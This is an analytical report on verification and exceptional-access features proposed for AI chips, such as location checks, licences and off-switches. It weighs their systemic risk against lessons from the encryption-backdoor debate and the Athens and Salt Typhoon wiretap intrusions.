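# Compute verification and exceptional access: which features of AI chips add systemic risk

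## What compute verification and exceptional access are

Compute verification means checking facts about AI chips, such as their location, number or workload, without relying on the owner's word. Supporters say checking a chip's location is harmless because the check reads no data and cannot stop the chip. Opponents compare location checks to the Clipper chip, an American encryption device of the 1990s that gave the government a built-in way to read users' communications. *The Chip Security Act*, a fact sheet from the advocacy group CAIS Action Fund, sets out the supporters' case for a US bill that would require location checks. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* makes the Clipper comparison.

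### AI chips and export controls

An AI chip is a processor designed to do huge numbers of multiplications at once, which is most of what training or running an AI model involves. Many are called GPUs, short for graphics processing units, because they descend from graphics cards. Developers wire them together in very large groups. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) gives more than 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips as a typical number for a leading system.

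O'Gara and colleagues also explain why governments that want influence over AI target hardware. Data and algorithms are easy to copy and move across borders, whereas a chip is a physical object that a seller can withhold. A few companies, mostly in countries allied with the United States, dominate the supply. High-end data-centre AI chips made up less than 0.00025% of all chips produced as of 2023, so a rule aimed at them can leave most other electronics unaffected.

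The US Commerce Department restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022 and tightened the rules a year later, to keep the chips out of military and surveillance use and to preserve an American lead. According to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), Commerce began requiring a licence in April 2025 for the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to comply with the earlier rules, and lifted the restriction in July. BISI's *AI Chip Smuggling* reports that in December 2025 the government announced it would allow exports of some other chips, including the H200.

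Once a chip has shipped, neither the exporter nor the Commerce Department can reliably tell who holds it. Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), told Tavenner in *Should We Track AI Chips?* that a chip may pass through a server manufacturer, a distributor and a reseller before it reaches a user. Each sale gives smugglers an opportunity. *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), a working paper from the Washington think tank CNAS, describes a smuggler who set up a shell company in Malaysia and ordered 2,400 chips from a reseller. The smuggler installed them in a local data centre to fool inspectors, then shipped them to China.

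### How many chips reach China

Tavenner cites an estimate that over 450,000 advanced chips were smuggled into China in 2024 and 2025, enough for one or two of the leading AI supercomputers of early 2026. Tavenner does not name the source, but Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, has a similar median estimate of 466,000 chips, with a 90% interval from 211,000 to about 1.09 million. Because many of those chips are faster than an H100, Epoch AI estimates that their combined computing power equals that of 660,000 H100s, roughly a third of all the AI computing power in China.

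Epoch AI estimated the number of smuggled chips in two ways. First, it collected indictments and press investigations about chips leaving the legal supply chain. The chips in these cases added up to almost 300,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, and Epoch AI scaled up that total to allow for undetected cases. Second, it multiplied the number of sellers on the Chinese grey market by their likely sales. The biggest unknown is what share of smuggling is detected. Detection rates of 10% and 80% imply very different totals, and Epoch AI could not confidently choose between them.

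An earlier model from CNAS (2025) shows how uncertain such figures are. Its estimates for 2024 alone ranged from 10,000 to several hundred thousand chips, with a median of about 140,000. The CAIS Action Fund quotes the median without the range. In CSET's *Tracking AI Chips* (September 2026), Feldgoise and two colleagues call the diversion "indisputable" and its exact volume unknown, which seems right. Epoch AI's count also excludes chips that stay in other countries and serve Chinese customers over the internet. A location check would not flag those chips, because they are at their declared locations.

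### How a chip proves what it is

An inspector can verify chips without using any of their built-in features, by walking through a data centre and counting them. Most of the disputed proposals rely instead on attestation, which is a statement about a chip's identity or software, signed with a secret key held inside the chip. Whoever has the secret key can sign a message, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature but cannot forge one.

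Nvidia already sells this function to customers who want to run sensitive work on rented machines, though it publishes only an outline of how it works. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, pieced together the rest for the H100 by intercepting traffic between the chip and its software. With one step added from Nvidia's own documentation, the random number, the procedure runs like this:

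1. During manufacture, the maker burns a secret key into tiny fuses in the silicon. Each chip gets a different key, and nobody can change it afterwards. The maker also issues a certificate, which is a signed record that the matching public key belongs to a genuine Nvidia chip.
2. The party that wants proof, called the verifier, sends the chip a fresh random number. The reply has to contain that number, so a recording of an old reply is useless.
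3. The chip takes a digital fingerprint of each piece of its firmware, the low-level software that starts and manages it. It signs a report containing the fingerprints. It computes the signing key for this from the burned-in secret and the firmware's fingerprints together, so different firmware yields a different key.
4. The verifier checks the signature and follows a chain of five certificates up to a root certificate that Nvidia signed for itself. It asks an online Nvidia service whether the company has revoked any of them. Then it compares the fingerprints with reference values from Nvidia, and a mismatch means that the chip is not in the expected state.

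The random number is a standard part of such schemes, and *TNIC* (2025), a design for a secure network card, also uses one. NVIDIA's *GPU Claims* documentation lists it among the fields of an attestation result, along with the hardware model, a unique identifier and whether the chip started up securely. In a location check, a trusted server at a known place also times the signed reply. The delay limits how far away the chip can be, as *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, from the news site Transformer, explains.

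The proof has weak points. Tee and Happel warn in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* that someone with physical access to a chip might be able to extract its key, and a smuggler has that access. The verifier also has to trust Nvidia at almost every step, for the certificates, the revocation list and the reference values, even though much of the design is not public. When Gu and colleagues probed an H100 in its protected mode, 1,042 fields in its control registers (small stores for settings and status) still returned non-zero values. No public document describes what the registers do, and the researchers ask Nvidia to explain why the exposed ones need to be accessible.

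### Firmware and signed updates

An H100 contains several small processors that run firmware and start in a fixed order. Before a piece of firmware runs, a component earlier in the startup sequence checks that it carries a valid signature from a trusted authority. The chip checks updates the same way. Nvidia signs each new version with a signing key and usually ships it with its driver software. A signing key is a secret key whose signature makes a device accept a message, licence or firmware update as genuine. The chip rejects firmware without a valid signature, which protects its owner from a hacker who tries to load an altered version.

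The arrangement also lets the maker keep some control over a chip after selling it, and features can be added years later. The CAIS Action Fund cites this as an advantage of location checks, which could be added through a software update without changing the hardware. Owners can normally delay updates, but some proposals would remove that choice. CNAS lists forced updates as a benefit of chip licences, because they would let makers fix security holes remotely.

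### Exceptional access and lawful intercept

Exceptional access is a built-in way for a government to reach data or functions that a system otherwise restricts to its users. For example, a messaging app could encrypt one copy of each message for the recipient and a second copy for the police.

Lawful intercept is an older arrangement that uses functions built into phone and internet networks to let authorities carry out court-ordered wiretaps. Police bring an order to a phone company, an employee enters the suspect's number, and the company's equipment sends the police a copy of each call. The phone company could already listen to ordinary calls, but the maker of a well-designed encrypted app cannot read its users' messages, so exceptional access requires adding a way to read them.

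Most people in the chip debate say "backdoor" instead of "exceptional access", which causes confusion. The CAIS Action Fund defines a backdoor as hidden, undocumented access and concludes that a location check, which would be open and documented, cannot be one. But secrecy is a poor test of what counts as a backdoor, because the US government publicly announced Clipper's access function. The Fund's better argument, in the same fact sheet, is that location-check software would not let anyone see a chip's data or the models it trains.

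The comparison with Clipper has nonetheless spread widely, and people apply it to different things. NVIDIA's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* uses it to argue against off-switches and hidden access, and does not mention location checks. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from CSIS, a think tank that does not sell chips, treats Clipper as a warning about security mandates in general. CGTN (2025), a Chinese state broadcaster with an interest in casting doubt on American chips, cites it as a precedent for surveillance built into hardware.

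### The proposed features, in order of power

The proposals differ a great deal in what they would let an outsider learn or do:

- Reporting identity or location: the chip signs a reply that shows which chip it is and, if a trusted server times the reply, roughly where it is.
- Reporting the workload: the chip, or equipment next to it, produces a signed record of the kind of computation it has run, for example how large a training run was.
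- Requiring a licence: the chip works only while it holds a signed permit for a limited amount of use, and it slows down or stops when the permit runs out.
- Stopping the chip: an off-switch lets someone other than the operator halt the chip or leave it unable to run.

Researchers mainly distinguish between reporting and licensing. O'Gara and colleagues separate mechanisms that let governments or auditors observe AI development from those that enforce rules on it. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) sorts 20 mechanisms into monitoring, verification and enforcement.

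The same component can be used for verification or exceptional access. Ansari notes that the H100 already has counters that track how many operations it performs, and extra logic could limit that number to a maximum set by a licence. The current counters would be unreliable against a determined cheat, because firmware interfaces can reach them. O'Gara and colleagues describe location checks that governments could combine with deactivating chips in prohibited countries. A check that runs purely in software and only answers a timed signal couldn't deactivate a chip unless somebody added that function.

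The Center for Cybersecurity Policy objects to both kinds of feature, for different reasons. It argues that a flaw in a location mechanism could reveal where chips sit inside sensitive government and military systems. It worries more that attackers could break in through the mechanism and disable the chips. The second danger depends on what else the mechanism connects to, and the Center bases much of its case on a clause in the Senate bill that orders a study of ways to change how illicitly acquired chips function.

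### Systemic risk

Systemic risk is the risk that one flaw, stolen key or order harms a large share of all systems at once. For example, a thief who steals a key that opens every laptop of one model can get into all of them, whereas stealing a laptop gives the thief only that one. The owners may not notice the theft of the key, because they still have their laptops.

AI chips already depend on some keys that affect a single chip and others that affect many. Someone who extracts the secret key from one H100 can impersonate that H100 until Nvidia revokes its certificate. Someone who obtained the private key behind Nvidia's root certificate could issue certificates for chips that do not exist, and verifiers everywhere would accept them. A stolen firmware signing key would do more damage, because the thief could sign software that every chip trusting the key would run, if the thief could also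 deliver it. A government could reach the same chips without theft by ordering Nvidia to sign such an update.

Nvidia warns that off-switches create "single points of failure", and says its GPUs are used in CT scanners, air-traffic radar and self-driving cars. Its list somewhat overstates the exposure, because it also includes game consoles and casino machines, while most proposals cover only data-centre chips. Still, the Center for Cybersecurity Policy points out that smugglers want the same chip models that American and allied governments, companies and infrastructure operators buy. A flaw in a feature meant for exports would therefore be present in their chips too. The maker's root and signing keys exist whether or not any government requires verification, so a new feature adds systemic risk when it creates another key with the same reach or gives an existing key more control over the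 chips.

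## The security case against mandated access, and the test it gives

The worry that one key could endanger every system that trusts it is older than AI chips. *The Risks of Key Recovery, Key Escrow, and Trusted Third-Party Encryption* (Abelson, Anderson and colleagues, 1997), written by eleven computer scientists while the US government was pressing for successors to Clipper, examined what would happen if governments could always obtain the keys to encrypted data. After the FBI's director and the British prime minister revived the demand in the 2010s, the same eleven and four others wrote *Keys Under Doormats* (Abelson, Anderson and colleagues, 2015). The paper concluded that government access would do even more damage than it would have in the 1990s, because far more of daily life now relied on encryption.

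Abelson and colleagues based their argument mainly on what governments wanted, and much less on the flaws of any one design. In 1997 governments wanted to get keys without the owner's knowledge, for phone calls as well as stored files, at any hour and within two hours of asking. Abelson and colleagues held that these requirements would create the same risks however engineers met them. The argument is therefore fairly easy to apply to chips, because a reader can check which of the requirements a chip feature shares. A location check, for instance, needs neither secrecy nor access to data.

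### Keys that users would otherwise delete

In older encrypted systems, the sender encrypted each message with a temporary key and then encrypted that key with the recipient's long-term public key. Anyone who recorded the messages and later stole the recipient's private key could read them all. In newer systems with forward secrecy, the two sides agree on a fresh key for each conversation, use their long-term keys only to prove who they are, and delete the fresh key afterwards. Someone who later steals the long-term keys cannot use them to read past conversations.

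A government can read past encrypted messages only if somebody has kept the keys. Abelson and colleagues wrote in 2015 that all known ways of storing keys with a third party were incompatible with forward secrecy, which relies on deleting keys after use. They also raised a problem with authenticated encryption, which uses the same key to hide a message and to prove that nobody has altered it. Anyone given that key can forge messages as well as read them.

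This objection applies only when the outsider needs the user to keep a secret that the user would otherwise destroy, so it mostly concerns content. A chip that signs a location reply has to keep its signing key anyway, and a thief who extracts the key learns nothing about past computations. The objection could also apply to workload verification if a rule made developers keep training records that they would normally delete. A looser version applies to the forced updates that CNAS counts as a benefit of chip licences, because they could stop a careful operator from testing new firmware before installing it.

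### Complexity

Every feature added to a system can interact with the others in ways nobody planned. "When it comes to security, complexity is not your friend," the NSA's former head of research said in 2013, in a remark that Abelson and colleagues quote.

*The Risks of Key Recovery, Key Escrow, and Trusted Third-Party Encryption* (1997) lists what a key-recovery centre would have to do for a single request. Its staff would have to confirm that the person asking was a real police officer, when the United States had over 17,000 law enforcement agencies. They would also have to authenticate the court order, match it to the right user and dates, recover the key, deliver it securely and keep a reliable log, all within the two-hour limit. The 2015 follow-up, *Keys Under Doormats*, is more concerned with software. Hundreds of thousands of developers would have to build and test access features,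 and testing would be harder because police would use the features in secret.

They give Heartbleed as an example of how a small mistake can create a serious vulnerability. Heartbleed was a flaw in the encryption software that about two-thirds of websites used. A programmer had left out an elementary check on the length of some data, and the mistake stayed in the code for two years and left 17% of all websites open to data theft. Heartbleed had nothing to do with government access, but it shows that even a simple feature can be unsafe. The faulty code handled a "heartbeat", a short message that one computer sends to find out whether another is still connected. The other computer only had to send the message back, much as a chip does in a location check.

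The objection applies to any mandated function, not only decryption, because its premise is that more code means more flaws and that attackers will find some of them. But it may carry less weight for AI chips, because much of the complexity behind the original concern came from the number of police forces, products and countries involved. A few companies make nearly all advanced AI chips, and a single agency might run the checks.

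Clipper's history also supports the objection less than it first seems to. Abelson and colleagues pointed out in 1997 that researchers had found several failures in Clipper, even though the NSA had designed it. According to the National Academies' *Decrypting the Encryption Debate* (2018), those weaknesses could have interfered with the government's access, but researchers found none that would have exposed conversations between users. So the added complexity made the access function unreliable but, as far as anyone discovered, did not make the phones less secure.

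Code left over from old encryption export rules is better evidence. In the 1990s the United States allowed companies to export encryption only if it was weak enough to break. It relaxed the rules around 2000, but the code for the weak mode stayed in many products. In 2015 researchers showed that an attacker could make some browsers and websites use it. In the same way, a location function could stay in AI chips after it was no longer needed.

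### Concentrated targets

A key that unlocks every user's data gives the same access to anyone who steals it. Engineers normally protect such a key by keeping it offline or splitting it among several holders, so that no single theft is enough. Abelson and colleagues argued that police would need access too quickly for either precaution to be practical. They pointed to the US Office of Personnel Management, which kept personnel records for much of the government. Because many agencies relied on its insecure systems, a single breach exposed sensitive data from all of them.

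Secrecy makes theft and misuse harder to notice. When a company recovers an employee's lost key, the employee usually knows. Government access has to work without the owner's knowledge, which removes what the 1997 paper calls "the first line of defense against misuse".

This objection works only if one credential reaches many systems and somebody must keep it ready for use. Both conditions can hold for a function that never touches content. But the damage depends on what the credential does, and a comparison in the 1997 paper fits AI chips well. Stealing the secret key of a certification authority, an organisation that vouches for other people's public keys, directly allows a thief only to forge certificates, whereas robbing a key-recovery agent may expose the secrets of all its customers.

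Nvidia's root key resembles the certification authority's key. A thief could use it to certify fake chips as genuine, but not to read anything on an honest owner's chips. The key to an off-switch would also be a signing key, but stealing it would be far worse because the thief could use it to make chips stop working. The risk depends less on whether a key signs or decrypts than on what the chip does when it receives a valid signature.

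Abelson and colleagues said their case also covered systems that give police direct access to unencrypted data. They likened exceptional access to a rule that all aircraft must be controllable from the ground. Such a rule might help in a hijacking, but the costs and risks are so large that nobody takes the idea seriously. The comparison applies closely to an off-switch but hardly at all to a location check, which is more like the transponders airliners already carry. Transponders report a plane's identity and altitude to controllers but can't be used to steer it.

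The collected reports can still become a target. A government that checks the location of every exported chip will end up with a map of the world's AI data centres, which a thief could copy without a signing key.

### Which governments get access

"Keys Under Doormats" (2015) suggests that jurisdiction may be the greatest obstacle. A British company whose messaging app has users in China might have to give the Chinese police access. French and German firms might not buy software that gives the US government access to their data when they could buy local software that does not. Somebody would also have to decide which countries respect the rule of law enough to take part. The same group had already warned in 1997 that a national agency might use its access to help its own country's companies.

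The premise is that the product crosses borders and that more than one government can make the same demand. That holds for any mandated function. If Washington can require an off-switch as a condition of sale, other governments can ask for one as a condition of import. But these demands conflict more for some functions than for others. Two governments can both receive a chip's signed location without interfering with each other, but they cannot both have the final say over whether the chip runs.

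The United States and its allies dominate the supply of AI chips, so for now the United States has more leverage over them than any country has over messaging apps. That leverage makes a rule easier to impose, but it does little to reassure the foreign buyers who would be subject to it. The National Academies noted that Americans would be just as unsettled if foreign vendors could unlock their phones.

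### The case for judging proposals one at a time

Ian Levy and Crispin Robinson were senior technical officials at GCHQ, the British intelligence agency that intercepts communications and also helps protect British networks. In *Principles for a More Informed Exceptional Access Debate* (2018), they complained that people were arguing about access in the abstract. They wrote that no real system is perfectly secure, and that users already trust companies to write decent code and guard their signing keys. A specific proposal is therefore best compared with the risks that people already accept.

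The two officials offered six principles. Governments should seek access only when they have a legitimate need and legal authority. Investigators should keep up with technology and should not expect to succeed every time. Governments should not get unfettered access to user data, access should not fundamentally change the trust between a company and its users, and the process should be transparent. The officials called a global key under government control "catastrophically dumb". They wanted a person at the company to carry out every request, which would limit how many the company could handle.

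They then described a method that might meet these principles. A messaging company could add the police to a suspect's group chat and suppress the notification that would normally appear on the suspect's phone. The messages would remain encrypted, but the police would also receive them.

Susan Landau, a co-author of *Keys Under Doormats*, praised the principles but rejected the method. Her *Exceptional Access* (2018) objected that the method would require a company to hide how its system works or show users a false list of participants. It would also change how participants agree on keys, complicating the protocol and making mistakes more likely. The *Open Letter to GCHQ* (2019) warned that the method would undermine the systems that tell users who they are talking to, according to ITPro's *Tech industry bands together to oppose GCHQ snooping*. Computer Weekly counted 23 civil society organisations,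 17 experts and seven companies and trade associations among the signatories, including Apple, Google and Microsoft. Levy replied, according to EachOther, that the idea was "hypothetical" and a starting point for discussion.

Landau has the stronger argument, since it is hard to see how a feature that works by deceiving users could preserve their trust. The case is also instructive for chips, because the harm would come from changing what the phone's owner can see, even though nobody proposed to break any encryption.

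The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, took a middle position. Their committee listed eight questions to ask of any proposal, covering its effectiveness, security, civil liberties, commerce, cost, consistency with existing law, international effects and oversight. The National Academies accepted that, to some degree, an access function "necessarily weakens" security and the lack of one hampers investigations. How much security suffers depends on design details, and the committee found the added risk difficult to quantify.

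*Moving the Encryption Policy Conversation Forward* (2019), from a working group convened by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and Princeton University, goes into more detail. The group included former FBI, CIA and NSA officials, civil rights advocates, and both Landau and Ronald Rivest, another author of *Keys Under Doormats*. The paper rejects as caricatures both the view that everyone should stop looking for ways to give access and the view that the police cannot protect the public without access to everything.

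The group divided the problem into parts and set aside the harder ones. It found no promising approach for messages in transit and advised against pursuing access to them for now. It thought data stored on mobile phones deserved more discussion, provided the key stayed on the phone and nobody could extract it without holding the phone. An attacker who defeated such a system could open only the phones in their possession, not the millions that a stolen central store of keys might open. The group endorsed no design, but it wanted people to test each proposal against scenarios such as a border search, a corrupt insider and a team of remote hackers, and to ask each time how many phones the attacker could open.

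The two camps differ less over method than this history suggests. Abelson and colleagues also asked governments for concrete technical requirements that outsiders could analyse. They disagreed with officials about what to do in the meantime, and thought legislators should reject any mandate without such requirements. That seems a sensible default for AI chips, because a bill that requires "location verification" could mean anything from a signed reply to a tracking system with a built-in off-switch.

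### Five questions for a chip feature

None of these groups was writing about AI chips. The five questions below are a new synthesis of their arguments, and nobody on either side has endorsed them.

1. Does the feature report, read or control? A reporting feature states a fact about the chip, such as its identity or rough location. A reading feature exposes the owner's data or models. A controlling feature changes what the chip does. The question comes from the contrast between a certification authority and a key-recovery agent, with control added because of the aircraft comparison.
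2. Who can trigger it, and can the owner see and refuse? An owner who sees each request can notice an unexpected one. Carnegie's group wanted an auditable record of every access and eventual disclosure to the phone's user. Refusal need not be free of consequences, since a government could treat a missing location reply as a reason to send an inspector.
3. How many chips does one stolen key or server reach? The 1997 authors called this the "scope" of a key. The answer may be one chip, one customer's chips or every chip of a given model.
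4. Can an update or a new rule enlarge it? A fixed circuit that can only sign a reply is harder to extend than firmware that already contains a disabled off-switch. Carnegie's group asked that there be no practical way to repurpose access to one phone for mass surveillance.
5. How much privileged code does it add to what is already there? Privileged code is software that can override a chip's other software or reach its memory. A feature that reuses the chip's existing signing function adds little. One that has to inspect every computation adds a good deal, in the place where a flaw does the most harm.

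The answers have to be considered together, because a feature that can control a chip, but only one at a time and with its owner present, may add less systemic risk than a reporting feature that runs a lot of new privileged code on every chip in the world.

### Why people accept automatic updates

Automatic software updates are a good trial for the questions because they are extremely powerful and most people accept them. The National Academies observe that a vendor who can send updates can change a device's software in any way it likes, which makes updates a form of control. The vendor triggers the update, and one stolen signing key could in principle reach every device that trusts the key. The function has no fixed limits, because the next update can contain anything. Such keys have been stolen before. Abelson and colleagues note that the malware Stuxnet and Duqu 2 relied on code-signing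 keys belonging to legitimate companies.

Updates do better on the other points. The owner can usually see that an update has arrived and can often postpone it. On a well-designed smartphone, nobody can install one until the owner has unlocked the device. The code that checks the signature is already there, so continuing to use it adds nothing.

The National Academies also compared an update key with a key for unlocking phones. Stealing an update key brings no immediate benefit, because the thief still has to write malicious software that works on the target and deliver it. Anyone holding a phone, such as a border guard, could use a stolen unlocking key at once. Vendors use update keys rarely, through a small group of trusted people, none of whom can release an update alone. They might receive thousands or tens of thousands of unlocking requests a year, which would probably mean giving more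 staff access to the key and creating more chances for abuse.

These differences partly explain why people accept updates, but the main reason is that updates protect the people who bear the risk. Without them, known flaws would stay unfixed on every device, so an owner who refuses all updates is usually less safe than one who installs them. Exceptional access gives a phone's owner no such protection, and an export check gives a chip's owner none either, since its benefits go to the government that ordered it. The five questions measure how much risk a feature adds, but not whether that risk is worth taking, which an owner and a government may reasonably judge differently.

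Whether people accept updates also depends on what they believe the updates are for. Landau warned that using updates to unlock devices would make customers distrust the companies that supply them. According to the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, companies and cybersecurity specialists feared that suspicious users would then be less likely to accept updates and would be more vulnerable to hackers. Supporters of the method replied that there was no empirical evidence yet that users would behave this way. The same uncertainty applies to plans to add location checks to AI chips through firmware. An operator who suspects that the next release contains an off-switch has a reason to delay installing it, along with any security fixes it includes.

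The fourth question is especially hard to apply to chips with updatable firmware, because they can all acquire new functions and a strict answer would be "yes" for almost every proposal. Levy and Robinson suggest a fairer baseline. They wrote that a company can already harm its users, and that an access function should not make that more likely or easier for an attacker to exploit. For a chip, the question becomes what the feature would add to the maker's existing power to rewrite the firmware. A server that regularly contacts every chip, staff who handle government requests and a law that obliges owners to respond would each make it easier to expand the feature later, even if the code on the chip stayed the same.

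## How built-in wiretap functions were turned against their owners

*Keys Under Doormats* mostly predicted what would go wrong if governments could get into encrypted systems. Phone networks are a test of those predictions, because many have had built-in wiretap access for decades. Intruders used it in Athens in 2004, and others reached it in the United States in a campaign that became public in 2024. In February 2026, the FBI found signs that somebody had broken into a network it uses to manage its surveillance.

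### How a lawful wiretap works

Police once tapped a phone by attaching equipment to its line. In a digital network, the phone company taps it using software in its switches, the large computers that connect calls. *The Athens Affair* (Prevelakis and Spinellis, 2007) describes the process for switches made by the Swedish company Ericsson. The employee handling the court order enters the suspect's number into a management program, which passes the request to separate software inside the switch. Whenever the suspect makes or receives a call, that software copies the conversation into a second stream and sends it to the police.

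The switch is a convenient place to listen because mobile networks encrypt a call only between each phone and its nearest base station. Between base stations, the call crosses the company's core network unencrypted. Encrypting it from one phone to the other would stop intruders from listening, but would also make lawful wiretaps very difficult.

Ericsson's design includes a safeguard against abuse. The management program keeps a list of the taps that employees have requested, and the switch keeps a list of the taps that are running. An auditor can compare the two lists, and a tap that appears only on the switch's list is probably unauthorised.

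Each step gives the phone company something new to protect:

| Step | What the company has to add | What an intruder could gain |
|---|---|---|
| An order arrives | Staff and records to handle orders | Details of investigations |
| An employee enters the number | A management program with a central list of targets | The whole list, and perhaps the power to add to it |
| The switch copies the call | Software that can duplicate any call passing through | The calls themselves |
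| The copy goes to the police | A connection from the core network to an outside agency | A ready-made way of sending calls elsewhere |
| The company keeps the tap secret | Limits on what customers and most staff can see | Time, because few people could notice an extra tap |

The copying software needs broad privileges because the police may ask to tap any number on the network. Taps are kept secret because suspects who knew about them would stop talking, but this secrecy leaves it to the few employees who run the system to detect misuse.

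### Athens, 2004 to 2005

In August 2004, days before the Olympic Games opened in Athens, somebody planted software in three switches belonging to Vodafone Greece, the country's largest mobile operator. The software tapped about 100 phones over the following months. The targets included the prime minister, Costas Karamanlis, and his wife, the ministers of defence, foreign affairs and justice, the mayor of Athens, several peace activists and an employee of the US embassy. During each call the switch sent a copy of the conversation to one of 14 mobile phones the intruders had registered. It also sent those phones text messages with details of the call, including the target's location.

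Vodafone Greece had not bought Ericsson's wiretapping option and did not have the management program that staff normally use to set up lawful taps. But in early 2003 its technicians had installed a switch software upgrade that included the part of the wiretapping system that copies calls. Ericsson mentioned this in a letter that came with the upgrade.

The planted software activated the copying function directly. Prevelakis and Spinellis stress how much skill this took. The intruders altered 29 of the roughly 1,760 blocks of code in the switch software while the switches kept handling calls. Ericsson had designed the switches to accept changes without restarting, because a restart would cut off calls, including emergency calls. Investigators later reconstructed the planted program, which was about 6,500 lines long. It stored the tapped numbers in its own area of memory, hidden from the rest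 of the switch. It also appears to have altered the tools technicians would have used to look for unfamiliar code.

The lack of the management program may have helped the intruders, because it left Vodafone with no list of requests to compare with the taps. But the planted software kept the numbers it tapped outside the switch's official registry, so comparing the two might have missed them anyway.

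Vodafone discovered the taps only because the intruders made a mistake. On 24 January 2005 the intruders updated their software, and the new version stopped some text messages from reaching their recipients. The switch generated an automatic failure report, and Vodafone asked Ericsson to investigate. Ericsson's engineers examined the switch's regular snapshots of its programs and data. They found two areas containing the tapped numbers, and then the intruders' program. Earlier snapshots held the same kind of evidence, but nobody had had a reason to examine them.

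Ericsson told Vodafone about the unauthorised software on 4 March. Four days later Vodafone's chief executive, Giorgos Koronias, ordered technicians to remove it. Prevelakis and Spinellis argue that this almost certainly warned the intruders, who could then switch off their phones before investigators located them. But in Prevelakis and Spinellis's own timeline, the intruders' phones made no calls after 4 March, which suggests that the warning may have come earlier.

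Much of the other evidence was also lost. The switches kept their transaction logs for only five days, to leave storage space for billing records. In July 2005, during the investigation, Vodafone upgraded two servers and wiped their access logs. It also destroyed the visitor books for one exchange when their normal retention period ended. In December 2006 the Greek communications privacy authority fined the company €76 million.

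When Prevelakis and Spinellis wrote in 2007, nobody had established who the intruders were, whether they had help from inside the company, or how many calls they had recorded. Investigators had also found no link between the taps and the death of Costas Tsalikidis, the head of network planning at Vodafone Greece. He was found dead, an apparent suicide, the day after the order to remove the software.

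The lesson for chips is that attackers can use a built-in capability even if the owner never has. Vodafone's managers could truthfully have said that they had no working wiretap system while attackers were using the company's switches to tap the prime minister. The attackers could rewrite a running switch, so they might have managed to write their own copying code, but the dormant function spared them that work. It also meant that their taps used the same kind of connection as a lawful one.

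Prevelakis and Spinellis also blame the age of the software. Ericsson and other manufacturers had added features such as conference calls and caller identification to their exchanges without removing the old code, some of which was 20 or 30 years old. The parts interacted in ways that confused both developers and auditors. The case illustrates the complexity objection, because a function that nobody at Vodafone used sat among more than a thousand other blocks, and routine maintenance did not reveal that somebody had started using it.

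### What American law requires

Vodafone got its copying function in an ordinary upgrade, but US law requires American phone companies to have one. Congress passed the Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act (CALEA) in 1994, after the FBI argued that digital networks were making its old methods useless. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates phone companies, later extended the law to internet providers.

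The FCC's *Protecting the Nation's Communications Systems from Cybersecurity Threats* (2025) sets out four duties that CALEA gives each company. The company must be able to intercept a particular customer's communications, provide call-identifying information (such as the numbers at each end of a call), and deliver both to the government. It must do all this unobtrusively, while protecting other customers' communications and keeping information about the surveillance secure.

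According to the Justice Department inspector general's report *The Implementation of the Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act*, the company must deliver the material in a format that the police can send over their own lines to a place away from the company's premises. The law therefore requires a route out of the network. Another provision, available on the government site govinfo, requires equipment manufacturers to supply whatever features their customers need to comply.

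Congress included some limits. Under Section 105, a company employee must act to start any interception inside the company's switching premises, and may do so only with a court order or other lawful authority, so the police cannot activate a tap by themselves. When the police have permission to collect only call records, the company may not use the system to give them a target's physical location, beyond what the phone number reveals.

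The law lets companies build their own wiretap system, buy one from an equipment manufacturer or use a third party. This avoids a single national system whose failure would expose every network, but it means that security varies from company to company. Crystal Morin, a former US Air Force intelligence analyst who now works for the security company Sysdig, complained in Nextgov/FCW's *It's time to rethink how wiretaps work after Chinese hack, experts say* that CALEA sets no minimum cybersecurity standards. Companies have a duty to protect other people's communications, but that duty does not specify which protections to install.

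### Salt Typhoon

In the autumn of 2024 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that hackers working for the Chinese state, a group Microsoft named Salt Typhoon, had penetrated the networks of AT&T, Verizon and Lumen, three large American telecom providers. The group may have spent months inside the systems that handle court-ordered wiretaps.

On 13 November 2024 the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect American networks, confirmed in a joint statement that hackers affiliated with China had compromised the networks of several telecommunications companies. The early reports had been open to other interpretations. In *China Possibly Hacking US "Lawful Access" Backdoor*, the security technologist Bruce Schneier (2024) took the newspaper's wording to mean that the hackers had attacked an intermediary between the government and the providers.

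The agencies said the hackers had stolen customers' call records, copied some of the information that American law enforcement had requested under court orders, and compromised the private communications of a limited number of people, most of them in government or politics. The agencies did not say whether the hackers had used the wiretap function to listen to anyone or had reached the private communications another way.

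At a briefing that December, a senior FBI official said the hackers had entered the systems that companies maintain under CALEA, but that those systems were one of several targets and "not necessarily" the way in, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Chinese telecom espionage began with 'much broader' aims, officials say* (2024). At two of the companies, investigators found that the hackers had explored other parts of the network before moving to the wiretap system. The official would not say which foreign intelligence surveillance systems the hackers had reached.

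According to media reports cited by Nextgov/FCW, the hack affected around 80 providers in the United States and abroad, and the hackers accessed the communications of some 150 prominent people, including associates of Donald Trump. The FCC says at least eight American companies were affected.

At at least two companies, the hackers reached the wiretap system after they were already inside. The official's wording leaves open that they entered through it elsewhere, but nobody has publicly shown that they did. The privacy group EPIC (2025) therefore went further than the evidence when it later said that the hack succeeded "by exploiting a system telcos were required to create" under CALEA. The Congressional Research Service, which advises Congress, was even more careful than the official. According to the law firm Alston & Bird's summary of its report, the hackers "may have infiltrated" the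 wiretap system and appeared to be looking for Chinese targets under US surveillance.

A foreign intelligence service can benefit from breaking into a wiretap system even if it never listens to a call. If it sees the list of targets, it can find out which of its agents the FBI has discovered. It can then withdraw them, or feed them false information for the FBI to overhear. Before wiretapping became a software function, a spy would have had to search paper files for this information or bribe somebody who knew it.

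According to the FCC, the hackers got in by exploiting publicly known flaws and other avoidable weaknesses, and did not need any previously undiscovered ones. Many of the breached systems lacked proper logs of what their devices were doing. Axios' *Telcos struggle to boot Chinese hackers from networks* (2024) reports that the government's advice to the industry in December 2024 included basic steps such as keeping logs, listing every device on the network and changing default passwords.

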